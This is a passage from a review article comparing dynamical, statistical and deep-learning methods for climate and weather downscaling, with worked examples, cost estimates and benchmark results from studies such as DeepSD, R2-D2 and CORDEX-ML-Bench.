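# Deep learning for climate and weather downscaling: how it compares with dynamical and statistical methods, and how far it can be relied on

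## What downscaling is and the three ways of doing it

Downscaling means inferring local weather or climate from the larger-scale state of the atmosphere. It usually starts from the output of a global climate model (GCM), a physics-based simulation of the whole climate system. Engineers sizing storm drains and planners worried about heat in a particular city need local numbers, but a GCM works on a much coarser scale. There are three ways to downscale: running a finer physics model over the region, fitting a statistical relationship to local measurements, or training a neural network on measurements or regional simulations.

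### Why a global model says little about a valley

A global model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores one temperature, one humidity and one wind for each cell at each level. *AR6 WGI Chapter10*, the regional climate chapter of the 2021 assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, puts the typical cell width at 100 to 200 km. Such a model simulates atmospheric motion with the right energy only at scales about three to five times larger than that. A single cell can contain an Alpine valley, the ridge above it and a city on the plain, and the model gives all three the same daily rainfall. The model also averages the terrain within each cell, so it leaves out the ridge that would force air to rise.

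Suppose a one-degree cell, about 100 km across, has an average of 10 mm of rain on some day. It covers 64 cells of one-eighth of a degree. Rain of 10 mm in every small cell fits that average, but so do 80 mm in eight of them and nothing in the other 56, and the eight could lie anywhere. Vandal, Kodra and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSD*, an early deep-learning study, call this an ill-posed problem, meaning one with many possible solutions. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, express it as a probability distribution:

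X_high ~ p(X_high | X_low, Z), with C(X_high) = X_low

Here X_low is the coarse field, X_high is a fine field compatible with it, Z is fixed local information such as topography, and C is the averaging that turns the fine field back into the coarse one.

Benestad (2026) objects to that framing because it starts from the single grid cell. *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections*, his critical review from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, argues that global models are skilful only above a minimum scale, so downscaling should draw on the large-scale patterns they reproduce well. The objection is fair, but it only makes the problem less severe. For example, a moist westerly flow makes rain on the western slopes more likely but doesn't determine which valley gets the cloudburst.

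### Running a finer physics model

Dynamical downscaling uses a regional climate model (RCM), which solves the same kind of equations as a global model but over a limited area, such as Europe. Its finer grid represents mountains and coastlines in more detail. In CORDEX, the international programme that coordinates such simulations, the grid spacing is typically 10 to 50 km. The modeller supplies wind, temperature and humidity from the global model along the sides of the area, and usually sea-surface temperatures from below. The regional model then calculates how the atmosphere changes in short time steps, over decades of simulated weather. Because its mountains are more detailed, it can simulate how a front drops its rain on the windward side of a range.

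Information normally flows one way, from the global model to the regional one. If the global model steers storms too far south, the regional model receives them in the wrong place and adds errors of its own. *Place-Based Climate Projections*, a primer from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), notes that users often still correct the regional model's output for bias. To separate the regional model's own errors from those it receives, modellers can instead drive it with a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model.

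The drawback is cost. Halving the grid spacing gives four times as many cells over the same area. It also roughly halves the permissible time step, because the calculation becomes unstable if a disturbance crosses too much of a cell in one step. The work therefore grows about eightfold:

cost per simulated year ∝ 1 / (Δx² · Δt) ∝ 1 / Δx³

where Δx is the grid spacing and Δt the time step. Going from 12 km to 3 km multiplies the cost by about 64, before any extra vertical levels. Reported speeds agree with this. Beucler and colleagues found that throughput, adjusted for hardware and model size, varied with grid spacing to the power 3.14. Their sample mixed physics models with learned ones, and they offer the fit as a description and not as a scaling law.

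A 3 km grid is nevertheless useful for simulating thunderstorms. They are too small for a 10 to 50 km grid, so models at that spacing represent them through approximate formulas. At a spacing of a few kilometres, which climate scientists call convection-permitting, modellers can switch off the formulas for deep convection and let the model simulate large storm clouds directly. *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* (Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) still describes large ensembles of century-long runs at that scale as computationally prohibitive.

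### Fitting a relationship to local observations

Statistical downscaling estimates local weather from large-scale fields using a function fitted to past data, instead of simulating the regional physics. The standard form is called perfect prognosis. The predictors, X, are large-scale fields from a reanalysis for each past day, such as pressure, humidity and temperature over a wide area. The target, y, is what a local station measured on the same day. The analyst fits a function f so that f(X) is close to y over several decades of days, then applies f, unchanged, to the same fields from a global model to get local values for the future.

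The function can be a regression. In the analogue method, it instead finds the past day whose large-scale weather most resembles that of the simulated day, and uses the past day's local weather as the result. Weather generators, a related family, produce random sequences of wet and dry days with realistic statistics. All of these methods need only a small fraction of the computing power that a regional model needs.

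Statistical downscaling depends on three assumptions listed in the IPCC chapter. The global model must simulate the predictors realistically and without bias, the predictors must carry the effect of greenhouse warming, and the fitted function must still hold in conditions outside the record. Wilby, Wigley and colleagues (1998), in *Statistical downscaling of general circulation model output*, show how important the second assumption is. They applied several methods, most based on pressure patterns or fitted rainfall statistics, to six regions of the United States. The downscaled changes in rainfall by 2080–2099 were generally smaller than those in the global model, and the researchers concluded that changes in atmospheric circulation were not the main cause of the global model's rainfall changes. A function fitted to pressure patterns alone cannot include increases in rain that occur because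 warmer air holds more moisture.

### Interpolation, bias adjustment and two worked examples

Interpolation is a simpler operation that is often called downscaling. It fits a smooth surface through the values at the centres of the coarse cells. The resulting map may have 10 km pixels, but it contains no more information than the original.

Bias adjustment changes a model's output so that its statistics match observed ones. It compares only the distributions of modelled and observed values, whereas statistical downscaling in the strict sense learns from pairs, such as the large-scale weather and the local rain on the same day. Analysts also use bias adjustment as a form of downscaling that needs little computing, by calibrating coarse output against fine-scale observations. Rampal and colleagues say that most available products are still global or regional projections with a simple bias adjustment,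 so it is worth finding out which method produced a "downscaled" dataset.

The closely related delta method takes the change from the global model and adds it to observations. Suppose an invented valley station has an observed July mean of 18.0 °C, and the model gives 21.0 °C for the same past period and 24.5 °C for the future. The model is 3 °C too warm, but the method uses only its change of +3.5 °C, so the future estimate for the valley is 18.0 + 3.5 = 21.5 °C. For rainfall, analysts usually use ratios. If the model's rainfall drops from 120 mm to 102 mm, the ratio is 0.85, and an observed 80 mm becomes 68 mm. Applied day by day, the method repeats the observed weather at a higher temperature, so heatwaves keep their old length and timing.

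Quantile mapping adjusts the whole distribution. Here are invented figures for rainfall on wet days in the past period:

| Percentile | Global model | Station |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 4 mm | 2 mm |
| 90th | 12 mm | 20 mm |
| 99th | 30 mm | 60 mm |

The rule is to find the rank of a simulated value among past simulated values and replace it with the observed value of the same rank:

x′ = F_obs⁻¹(F_mod(x))

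where F_mod and F_obs are the cumulative distributions, the functions that turn a rainfall amount into its percentile. A simulated day of 12 mm becomes 20 mm. A day of 15 mm lies one sixth of the way from 12 to 30, so it becomes one sixth of the way from 20 to 60, or 26.7 mm.

Suppose climate change raises the model's own 90th percentile from 12 to 15 mm, an increase of 25%. After mapping, it rises from 20 to 26.7 mm, or 33%. The correction has altered the climate-change signal (the difference between future and past), which is often what the user wanted. Some variants therefore preserve the model's change at each percentile, either by adding it (20 + 3 = 23 mm) or by multiplying (20 × 1.25 = 25 mm). The additive version is essentially the equidistant method, which *Data Driven Deep Learning for Correcting Global Climate Model Projections of SST* (2025) describes as the de facto standard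 for correcting climate-model bias.

Applying a change by addition or by multiplication can give very different results. *Towards more realistic climate model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a low quantile of solar radiation that rises from 10 to 200. Multiplying a corrected value of 100 by the ratio of 20 would give an unrealistic 2,000, while adding the difference of 190 would give a reasonable 290. The paper recommends addition wherever possible. It uses a ratio only when the quantity cannot fall below zero and the ratio is less than 1, because subtraction could then give a negative value.

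Simple quantile mapping also doesn't add local weather patterns. If one coarse cell covers ten stations, all ten take their rank from the same simulated value, so their heaviest rain always falls on the same day.

### Training a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a nonlinear step, such as setting negative results to zero. Networks for maps usually use convolutional layers, which slide one small grid of weights across the whole field, so the same local pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. *Are Deep Learning Methods Suitable for Downscaling Global Climate Projections?* (González-Abad and Gutiérrez, 2024) presents such networks as another form of the function f in perfect prognosis. The same network becomes an RCM emulator when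 it is trained to reproduce regional simulations instead of observations.

Training needs a loss function, a single number that measures how far the network's maps are from the true ones. The loss in *DeepSD* is the squared error summed over n training examples:

L(Θ) = Σᵢ ‖F(Xᵢ; Θ) − Yᵢ‖²

Θ stands for all the weights, Xᵢ for a coarse input and Yᵢ for the matching fine map. The computer calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this with new batches of examples, millions of times for *DeepSD*.

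A network with enough weights can fit random patterns in its training days as well as real relationships, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will work on new days. Researchers therefore test the network on data kept out of training. Vandal and colleagues trained on the 9,496 days from 1980 to 2005 and tested on the 3,287 days from 2006 to 2014. This split tests how well the network handles new days from much the same climate, but not how well it would handle a climate three degrees warmer.

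### From small networks to generative models

Neural networks were applied to downscaling almost as soon as the term came into use. *Climate downscaling* (Hewitson and Crane, 1996) described "downscaling" as a term of recent years, and a 1998 comparison by Wilby and colleagues included a small network. The network produced far too many wet days at the test stations (76% of days, against 37% observed), but it reproduced the variability of monthly totals almost exactly (a standard deviation of 54.6 mm, against 54.8 mm observed). The IPCC's *Intercomparison of Statistical Downscaling Methodologies*, from its 2001 assessment, also cites work in which the simple analogue method did as well as a network.

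Small networks could not take whole maps as input, so researchers had to reduce the atmosphere to a few summary numbers by hand. *An artificial neural network technique for downscaling GCM outputs* (Chadwick, Coppola and Giorgi, 2011) was an early case of emulation. Its network, trained on data from 1960–1980, reproduced a regional model's average temperature and rainfall for 1981–2000 with reasonable accuracy.

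In 2017, *DeepSD* brought super-resolution from photography to downscaling. Super-resolution networks learn to sharpen blurred pictures by training on pairs of blurred and sharp ones. Vandal and colleagues treated daily US rainfall as the picture and elevation as an extra colour channel. They chained three networks, each doubling the resolution, to go from about 100 km to 12.5 km. At 1,000 test locations, the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical daily miss, was 2.53 mm, compared with 4.41 mm for a standard method that interpolates the coarse rain and rescales it locally. The improvement looks much smaller against a regularised linear regression, which had an error of 2.65 mm. The coarse inputs were averages of the same observations used as the target, so the scores do not include the errors of any global model.

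That last point became the main complaint about super-resolution. Rainfall is among the variables that global models simulate least well, and a network whose only weather input is coarse rainfall gets no information about the circulation that produced it. Other researchers used large-scale atmospheric variables as input instead. DeepESD, which Baño-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2020 for Europe, is a simple example. According to *Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning* (2023), it has three convolutional layers with 50, 25 and 10 filters, then a linear layer with 10,870 outputs, one for each point of the target grid. Because networks trained on squared error tend to smooth out fine detail and extremes, researchers have since turned towards generative models, which produce many plausible maps for one input.

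Rampal and colleagues counted downscaling papers from 1985 to 2025 and found that those using machine learning have multiplied since 2017. By 2024–2025, their annual number was approaching those for conventional statistical and for dynamical downscaling, which both seem to have levelled off. The machine-learning papers come mostly from China, the United States, Western Europe, India, Canada and Australia. This growth doesn't prove that the methods work, and Benestad points out that the neural networks of the 1990s led to no breakthrough in the following two or three decades. He suggests that data were too scarce, methods were too immature, or machine learning is the wrong tool for this problem. Data are now clearly more plentiful and methods more mature.

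### Forecasts and projections

The same network can refine tomorrow's forecast or a projection for the 2080s, but only the forecast can soon be checked against observations. A forecaster who predicts 40 mm of rain for a valley on Tuesday can read the rain gauge on Wednesday. After one season, the forecaster has dozens of such comparisons and can tell if the method is failing.

Climate projections are used to estimate the statistics of weather, such as the average, the share of wet days and the size of a once-in-20-years storm, and how each responds to greenhouse gases. They don't predict the weather on particular days. Even for the past, simulated and observed weather can't be compared day by day, because a freely running global model generates its own sequence of weather, and its 14 July 1995 is unrelated to the real one. Benestad concludes that methods should predict the statistics directly,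 for instance the frequency of wet days and the mean rainfall on them, since these are more predictable than single days. Most learned models, including *DeepSD*, still produce daily maps, and the statistics are calculated from them afterwards.

Measurements won't show whether a projection was right for decades, whichever method produced it, and users have to decide on drains and dams well before then. The main substitute for those measurements is to treat a simulated future as the real one and test whether a method trained on the simulated past can reproduce it.

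## Choosing between a physics model, a statistical method and a learned model

Nobody can check a projection for the 2080s before using it, so the choice between the three approaches has to rest on indirect evidence: how much computing each one needs, how well it performed in direct comparisons with another approach, and whether there is a physical reason to trust it in unprecedented weather. No approach is best on all three criteria, and one of the strongest results so far comes from combining two approaches.

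### How many simulations each approach can afford

Local projections depend on the global model, the emissions path and chance variations in weather, so planners want many simulations, but each one takes a lot of computation with a regional model. Lopez-Gomez, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical-generative downscaling of climate model ensembles*, note that enough computing power to simulate the whole planet at 100 km would not be enough to simulate an area the size of Spain at 10 km. This roughly fits the rule that computation grows with the cube of the resolution, since Spain covers about a thousandth of the Earth's surface and a grid ten times finer needs a thousand times more computation per square kilometre. The computing demand limits how many scenarios can be downscaled. In Australia, for example, modellers have downscaled only two of the five main emission scenarios to high resolution,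 according to Curran, Hobeichi and colleagues (2025) in *Generate the Forest before the Trees*.

Curran and colleagues also estimate that one regional simulation over Australia emitted about 1,032 kg of CO₂, and another, with a different regional model, 588 kg. Training their network emitted about 50 kg, and applying it to a global model emitted 2 kg. Downscaling ten global models would therefore emit about 70 kg with the network, against 6 to 10 tonnes with a regional model. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because a regional model produces the full three-dimensional atmosphere and the network only four surface fields. This network was also trained on a reanalysis. An RCM emulator is trained on regional simulations, so its total would include the emissions from running those at least once.

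Statistical methods can need even less computing. Benestad reports that a well-designed one can downscale more than 1,000 global simulations in a few hours on an ordinary server or even a laptop, and he contrasts this with about 48 hours of training on graphics processors for a learned model. However, he is comparing the time to apply a statistical method with the time to train a network, which happens only once. Training times also vary widely. Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026), in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*, trained a rainfall network for West Africa in about 16 minutes on a single graphics card. Rampal and colleagues warn that training on a whole continent at sub-daily steps can still take substantial computing power and several terabytes of storage, which some institutions lack. For most users, though, computing requirements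 are a reason to avoid the regional model but only a weak reason to prefer a statistical method to a network.

### Networks against the standard statistical rival

The statistical method that learned models most often face is bias correction and spatial disaggregation (BCSD). For daily rainfall, it starts with quantile mapping, which corrects the coarse model's rain against observations averaged to the same coarse grid. It then divides the corrected value by the long-term mean for that cell and time of year, interpolates this ratio to the fine grid, and multiplies it by the long-term mean of each fine pixel:

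local rain = local mean × (corrected coarse rain / coarse mean)

In an invented example, a grid cell has a July mean of 6 mm a day. If today's corrected value is 12 mm, the ratio is 2, so a ridge with a July mean of 10 mm a day gets 20 mm and a valley with a mean of 3 mm gets 6 mm. If tomorrow's ratio is 0.5, they get 5 mm and 1.5 mm. Ignoring the interpolation between cells, the ridge always gets 3.3 times as much rain as the valley, regardless of wind direction. BCSD therefore reproduces the distribution of rainfall almost by construction, but it cannot locate a particular storm.

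*Intercomparison of Machine Learning Methods for Statistical Downscaling* (Vandal, Kodra and Ganguly, 2017) compared seven methods on daily rainfall in the northeastern United States, training on 1980–2004 and testing on 2005–2014. The convolutional network was small, with 8 filters in its first layer and 2 in its second. The researchers trained a separate network for each season, each on about 2,300 days of data. The network underestimated rainfall by 3.27 mm a day and typically missed annual totals by 1,204 mm, against 205 mm for bias correction with spatial disaggregation (BCSD), a simpler statistical method. For the wettest five-day spell of each month, its correlation with observations was 0.33, compared with 0.73 for BCSD. The researchers concluded that directly applying the machine learning methods then available brought no improvement over simpler methods.

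That network design is now outdated, but it followed day-to-day variation in rainfall slightly better than BCSD did (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.52). A linear regression with a penalty on large weights did better than both, at 0.64.

The same split appears nine years later with a far larger network. Sagna and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the input map in stages and then rebuilds it at full resolution, on the June–October rainy seasons of 2000–2018. The target was satellite rainfall on an 11 km grid. These are the results for 2021–2024, with a third column for the network's output after quantile mapping:

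| Measure | BCSD | U-Net | U-Net, then quantile mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with observed daily rain | 0.477 | 0.613 | 0.578 |
| Root-mean-square error (mm a day) | 11.18 | 8.61 | 9.96 |
| 99th percentile, relative to observed | 1.05 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Share of values above 50 mm a day (observed: 1.1%) | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Variability at 100 km scale, relative to observed | 35% | under 0.2% | 4% |

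The raw network predicts when and roughly where it rains much better than it predicts how hard. Quantile mapping corrects most of the error in intensity but adds very little spatial detail. With it, the network detects 35% of the occasions with more than 40 mm of rain, up from 20%, but 72% of its predictions of such rain are false alarms, up from 53%. Over land, the raw network did worse than BCSD at detecting rain that heavy, on a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

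The inputs also differed. BCSD received only the reanalysis model's own rainfall, while the U-Net received 18 fields of humidity, temperature, wind and pressure-level height. The test therefore compares each method combined with its inputs, and can't isolate the value of the network itself. It still suggests that someone who only needs realistic rainfall intensities at present has little reason to switch from BCSD to a network of this kind.

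There is less evidence for choosing a method for a warmer climate. *Are Deep Learning Methods Suitable for Downscaling Global Climate Projections?* describes a pseudo-reality test in Spain by Hernanz and colleagues, which used a simulation in place of the real future. For temperature, neural networks performed better than analogues, linear regression and support vector machines (an older machine-learning method). For rainfall, all the machine-learning methods performed about equally.

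### The Nordic ranking and its composite score

*Deep Learning-Driven Downscaling for Climate Risk Assessment of Projected Temperature Extremes* (Loganathan, Zea and colleagues, 2025) compares ten ways of getting daily maximum and minimum temperatures at ten Nordic stations from one global model, NorESM2-LM. A vision transformer, a network that cuts a map into patches and learns how they relate to one another, scored highest at 0.92. Two other deep networks scored 0.90 and 0.87, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.83. Linear regression scored 0.75, quantile mapping 0.70 and the delta method 0.66. The raw global model scored lowest at 0.58.

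These numbers are not percentages of accuracy. The scoring method, TOPSIS, imagines an ideal method with the best value on every criterion and an anti-ideal one with the worst. It then measures how far each real method lies from both:

score = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

A method at a distance of 0.02 from the ideal and 0.23 from the anti-ideal scores 0.23 / (0.02 + 0.23) = 0.92. The best and worst results among the compared methods define the ideal and anti-ideal, so adding a very poor method can raise the other methods' scores even if their temperature estimates stay the same.

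The choice of criteria matters as much as the formula. Loganathan and colleagues used ten, and at least five of them (root-mean-square error, mean absolute error, correlation and two closely related measures of explained variance) measure how well a method's output matches the observed series value by value. The delta method and quantile mapping are not designed to produce such a match. Another criterion is the "time of emergence", the year in which warming becomes distinguishable from natural variability. Loganathan and colleagues count an earlier year as better, so the vision transformer, which puts it around 2032, scores higher than the random forest, which puts it eight years later. But nobody knows the right year yet, and a method that exaggerated the warming would also score well.

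The vision transformer's typical error was only 1.0 to 1.2 °C, much less than temperatures in Scandinavia vary from day to day. It isn't clear how any network could recover those variations from the output of a global model, whose day-to-day weather doesn't follow the real sequence.

The tests covered 2001–2014, when the climate was only slightly warmer than in the training years, 1951–2000. They did not assess rainfall or whether the networks get the right amount of future warming. The ranking is so far weak evidence that a planner should replace quantile mapping with a vision transformer.

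### A learned model next to a regional model

Researchers seldom compare learned and regional models against the same observations. Curran and colleagues did so for Australian rainfall, using a diffusion model (a generative network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps). They trained it on a reanalysis and then applied it to several global models.

With the global model MIROC5 as input, the typical error in mean annual rainfall was 118% for the network and 38% for the regional model CCAM. The network did better on the size of the seasonal cycle, with a normalised error of 0.45 against 0.78. The two were nearly equal on the spatial pattern, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.87. An Australian benchmark sets limits of 75% for the error in annual rainfall and 0.6 for the seasonal error, so the network fails on annual rainfall and CCAM fails on the seasonal cycle.

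The regional model, CCAM, had a clearer advantage with the coarsest input, which came from the global model GFDL-ESM2M. Two versions of CCAM reached spatial correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, compared with 0.71 for the diffusion model and −0.13 for a transformer network, whose wet and dry areas bore no useful relation to the real ones. Curran and colleagues advise against using their model as a direct replacement for dynamical downscaling in rainfall policy until they fix the errors in rainfall totals. In a later test on one year of reanalysis, taking the logarithm of rainfall before training cut the root-mean-square error by 48%. Curran and colleagues did not test the model on future climates, where a regional model's equations should matter most.

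### R2-D2: physics first, then a diffusion model

Lopez-Gomez and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, divide the work between a regional model and a network. The regional model WRF first takes each global simulation to a 45 km grid over the western United States and its surroundings. A diffusion model called R2-D2 then refines the result to 9 km, replacing a second and much more expensive run of WRF. It generates only the difference between the fine map and a smoothly interpolated coarse one:

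9 km map = interpolated 45 km map + generated difference

The inputs include temperature, humidity, wind, rainfall, radiation and snow from the 45 km run, along with terrain height on a 9 km grid. The network produces six surface fields together, and each new draw of random noise gives another plausible set.

Global models differ in their grids and in their formulas for clouds and turbulence, so a network trained on one may make errors when applied to another. Besides adding detail, the WRF stage puts all their output on the same grid with the same regional physics, so the network has only one mapping to learn. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues could therefore train it on 80 years of simulation driven by one global model, CanESM5, and apply it to seven others.

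The saving follows from simple arithmetic. Let the 45 km stage cost 1 unit per global model. The 9 km stage covers about a third of the area at five times finer spacing, so the cubic rule gives 5³/3, or about 42 units. The reported figure is roughly 40. Downscaling eight global models entirely with WRF then costs 8 × (1 + 40) = 328 units. The hybrid needs eight cheap runs and one expensive run to train on, or 8 + 40 = 48 units. That is a saving of 85%. For N global models:

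saving = 1 − (N + 40) / (41N)

The computing saved depends on how many global models a group downscales. The saving is zero for one model, 49% for two and 93% for twenty, and it can never exceed 97.5%. The 85% figure also leaves out the computing needed to train and run the network. Training takes 5.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors, which then produce about 800 maps an hour, so a year of hourly maps takes 11 hours.

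For the test, the researchers took WRF's own 9 km output for 2095–2096 as the truth, under a high-emission scenario. They generated 32 maps for each time and measured the error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here y is the true value, and X and X′ are two members of the ensemble. The second term improves the score as spread increases. A method that returns only one map has no spread, so its CRPS is its mean absolute error. R2-D2's CRPS was over 40% lower than BCSD's on every field considered.

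Part of that margin comes from using CRPS to compare an ensemble with BCSD's single map. If errors follow a bell curve, a perfectly calibrated ensemble has a CRPS 29% lower than the best possible single map, even when both give the same most likely value. But Lopez-Gomez and colleagues also found lower root-mean-square errors for R2-D2, so scoring doesn't explain the whole advantage.

R2-D2's advantage over BCSD is clearer when several variables have to be consistent with each other. One simulation produces its strongest Santa Ana event of autumn 2095 on 13 November, when hot, dry desert air blows through the mountain passes towards the Californian coast. R2-D2 reproduced the belt of high fire danger along the Santa Clara River valley and out over the Channel Islands. BCSD, which corrects wind and humidity separately, reproduced neither the strength nor the shape of the danger zone.

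For someone with a fixed computing budget, the most useful comparison is between R2-D2 on all eight global models and WRF on only four. The four full WRF runs took 164 units of computing and R2-D2 took 48, yet R2-D2's error for extreme summer heat stress (the 99th percentile) was over 25% lower. Even BCSD, applied to all eight models, could beat the four WRF runs for temperature and rainfall, because the global models differ so much on these that leaving out half of them does more harm than crude downscaling. For wind, on which the global models differ less, the four WRF runs beat BCSD.

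The test was narrower than a general comparison of BCSD with AI. Both methods started from WRF's 45 km output, and the researchers had corrected the global models' biases before running WRF. The network was trained on years up to 2094 in the same scenario, so the climate of 2095 was not new to it. WRF's output was also used as the truth, so reproducing any error WRF makes over the Rockies counted as correct. The results are good evidence that a diffusion model can replace WRF's last step, which takes the most computation, but they don't show how closely either model matches the real climate of 2095.

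### Benestad's objections and the reply from emulators

Benestad thinks papers of this kind make learned models look better than they are, because researchers compare them with weak statistical methods and ignore better ones. His objection is valid, since the usual baseline is BCSD, which cannot adapt its local pattern to the day's weather. The advantage shrinks or disappears with stronger baselines. A regularised regression came within 5% of *DeepSD*'s error, and a regression outperformed the network in the 2017 intercomparison.

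Benestad prefers methods that predict the parameters of a probability distribution instead of daily weather. For rainfall, two parameters may be enough: the share of wet days, f, and the mean rainfall on those days, μ. The analyst combines reanalysis and global-model fields into one dataset and extracts the main patterns of variation they share, typically seven. A regression then links the strength of these patterns to the observed f and μ at each station. Applying the regression to the global model's projection gives future values of f and μ. Because the patterns come from both sources, the regression uses features that the global model can produce.

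The extremes then follow from the shape of the curve. If wet-day amounts follow an exponential distribution, a simple choice, the chance that a day brings more than x mm is:

P(rain > x) = f · exp(−x/μ)

Suppose an invented station has rain on a fraction f = 0.30 of days, with a mean wet-day total of μ = 8 mm. The chance of more than 40 mm on any day is 0.30 × exp(−5) = 0.0020, or 0.74 days a year. If μ rises by 15% to 9.2 mm while f falls to 0.28, the chance becomes 0.0036, or 1.32 days a year. This method avoids the network's smoothing of extremes because it doesn't average over daily maps. The 15% rise in μ alone would make such days 92% more frequent, but that figure depends on the assumed exponential distribution. If real storms have a fatter tail, the estimate is too low.

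Benestad argues that mathematics holds everywhere and at all times and can make up for scarce data. The formula does hold, but only data can show whether a station's rainfall follows it. The fitted link between large-scale patterns and μ could also change as the climate warms, just as a network's weights could become outdated. The method also doesn't provide what many users need, such as a daily sequence for a river model or a map of one storm across a catchment. It is a serious candidate for estimating how often heavy rain falls at stations, using hundreds of global simulations, but none of the head-to-head tests above included it.

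Benestad's other main objection is that researchers test learned models in the present climate, where a model with millions of adjustable weights ought to do best, and then use them for a different one. This objection applies fully to the West African, Nordic and Australian tests. Emulators are the best answer to it, since they can learn from simulations of the future as well as the past. Benestad himself accepts that they accurately reproduce simulated changes in mean and extreme rainfall, provided that their training included future periods. Researchers have applied emulators to ensembles of up to about 40 simulations from a single global model, which is more than most groups could run with a regional model.

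Rampal and colleagues, writing for the CORDEX task force on machine learning, agree with Benestad about models trained only on past observations. Their 40-model comparison, CORDEX-ML-Bench, also found limits to how well such models extrapolate. They are cautiously optimistic about emulators. One emulator, a diffusion model for the United Kingdom, captured the main features of the simulated change in daily rainfall up to the 99.9th percentile, with some error in the size of the change. Other emulators have underestimated changes in extremes, and all of them inherit the errors of the regional model they copy. Benestad's objection therefore still applies to networks trained on observations, but it is much weaker for emulators trained on simulations of a warmer climate.

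### Which approach for which purpose

Researchers who build emulators still see a role for regional models. *Potential for Machine Learning Emulators to Augment Regional Climate Simulations* (Kendon, Addison and colleagues, 2025) lists what emulators must still do before climate services can rely on them: capture extremes, keep different variables consistent, account for the climate system's memory (such as dry soil that prolongs a heatwave), and work with global models they weren't trained on. If emulators can do this, Kendon and colleagues propose that modellers shift to running regional models at the highest resolution and complexity that computing resources allow, over the full range of conditions including high-end warming, and use emulators to produce many more simulations.

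The choice can also depend on the resolution needed. *Are Deep Learning Methods Suitable for Downscaling Global Climate Projections?* reports that about 40% of users ask for projections at 1 km or finer, while regional models usually run at roughly 10 km. A method trained on observations can match their resolution, but it then depends on their quality.

| Purpose | Sensible choice now | What would change it |
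|---|---|---|
| Studying how storms, snow or sea breezes respond to warming beyond past experience | Regional model, as fine as the budget allows | Learned models that stay accurate well outside their training climate |
| Covering many global models and scenarios where some regional simulations exist | Emulator, or a hybrid such as R2-D2, checked against regional runs kept out of training | Failure on those runs, or a need for only one or two global models |
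| Daily local weather where good observations exist but regional simulations don't | Regression and a network, both trained on observations and compared | A clear winner in a pseudo-reality test, or new regional simulations to train on |
| Changes in average temperature for a first planning study | Delta method or quantile mapping | A need for changes in the length or timing of heatwaves |
| Frequency of heavy rain at stations, from hundreds of global simulations | Distribution-parameter method | A need for daily sequences or maps, or a poor fit to observed extremes |
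| Fire weather and other hazards that combine several variables | Regional model, or a generative model that produces the variables together | Evidence that the learned model breaks the links between variables |

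## Choosing what to train on: observations or regional simulations

A learned model reproduces the patterns in its training data, so the choice of data largely determines what the model is suited to. Observations record the real climate but cover only the past, whereas regional simulations can run to 2100, although the climate they describe is a model's.

### What observations offer and where they run out

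Training on observations is a form of perfect prognosis in which a network learns to predict local observations from reanalysis fields. Its main strength is that the network learns from real measurements. If cold air pools in a valley too narrow for a 10 km regional model to resolve, a thermometer there still records it, and the network can learn which weather conditions cause it.

Baño-Medina, Iturbide and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability and explainability of deep learning emulators for regional climate model projections*, count the lack of observations in many regions, especially at fine resolution, among the main drawbacks of training on observations. Gridded datasets fill the gaps by interpolation, but an estimate for a point 80 km from the nearest gauge then counts as much in training as a measurement.

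Most records are also too short to contain many extremes. If a storm of some size has a 5% chance of hitting a site each year, the chance that a record of n years contains none is:

P(no such storm) = 0.95ⁿ

That gives 42% for 17 years and 16% for 36 years. Training on many sites together helps, though neighbouring sites often share the same storms.

Observational datasets also differ from one another. *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) compares four sources of rainfall over land: the reanalysis ERA5, a bias-corrected dataset based on it (W5E5), satellite estimates on a 0.1° grid (IMERG), and station measurements gridded at 1° (REGEN). It uses 17 years of IMERG and 36 years of the others. A 1° cell averages rain over about 100 km, so REGEN can't show the peak of a thunderstorm, while IMERG might. A network trained on one dataset also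 learns that dataset's errors, and testing it against the same dataset won't reveal them.

### Why a simulation can supply the future

An RCM emulator learns from a regional simulation in place of observations. The simulation has a value for every grid cell on every day, including days in the 2090s, so the training data can include a hot climate. Networks trained only on the past tend to underestimate simulated warming.

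The disadvantage of training on regional simulations is that the regional model's errors become part of the target. If the model produces too much rain on windward slopes, the network is trained to do the same. Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues (2026) state in *CORDEX-ML-Bench* that their benchmark measures how well a network reproduces the regional model, including its biases. Even an emulator with a perfect score would be only as realistic as the regional model. Users can still adjust the emulator's output against observations, as they often do with regional models.

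An emulator also needs an existing regional simulation to train on. The benchmark supplies 20 simulated years from the past (1961–1980) and 20 from the end of the century (2080–2099) for each of its three regions. In their task-force paper, Rampal and colleagues treat the minimum amount of training data as an open question, but say that rainfall extremes need longer simulations.

### A worked case: temperature over southern France

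In *Regional Climate Model emulator based on deep learning*, Doury, Somot and colleagues (2021) built an emulator of the French regional model ALADIN. They trained it to reproduce ALADIN's daily near-surface temperature on a 12 km grid of 64 by 64 points, covering an area that includes the Pyrenees, the French Alps and the Balearic Islands. The driving global model, CNRM-CM5, has cells about 150 km across, so it represents the area's mountains and islands barely or not at all.

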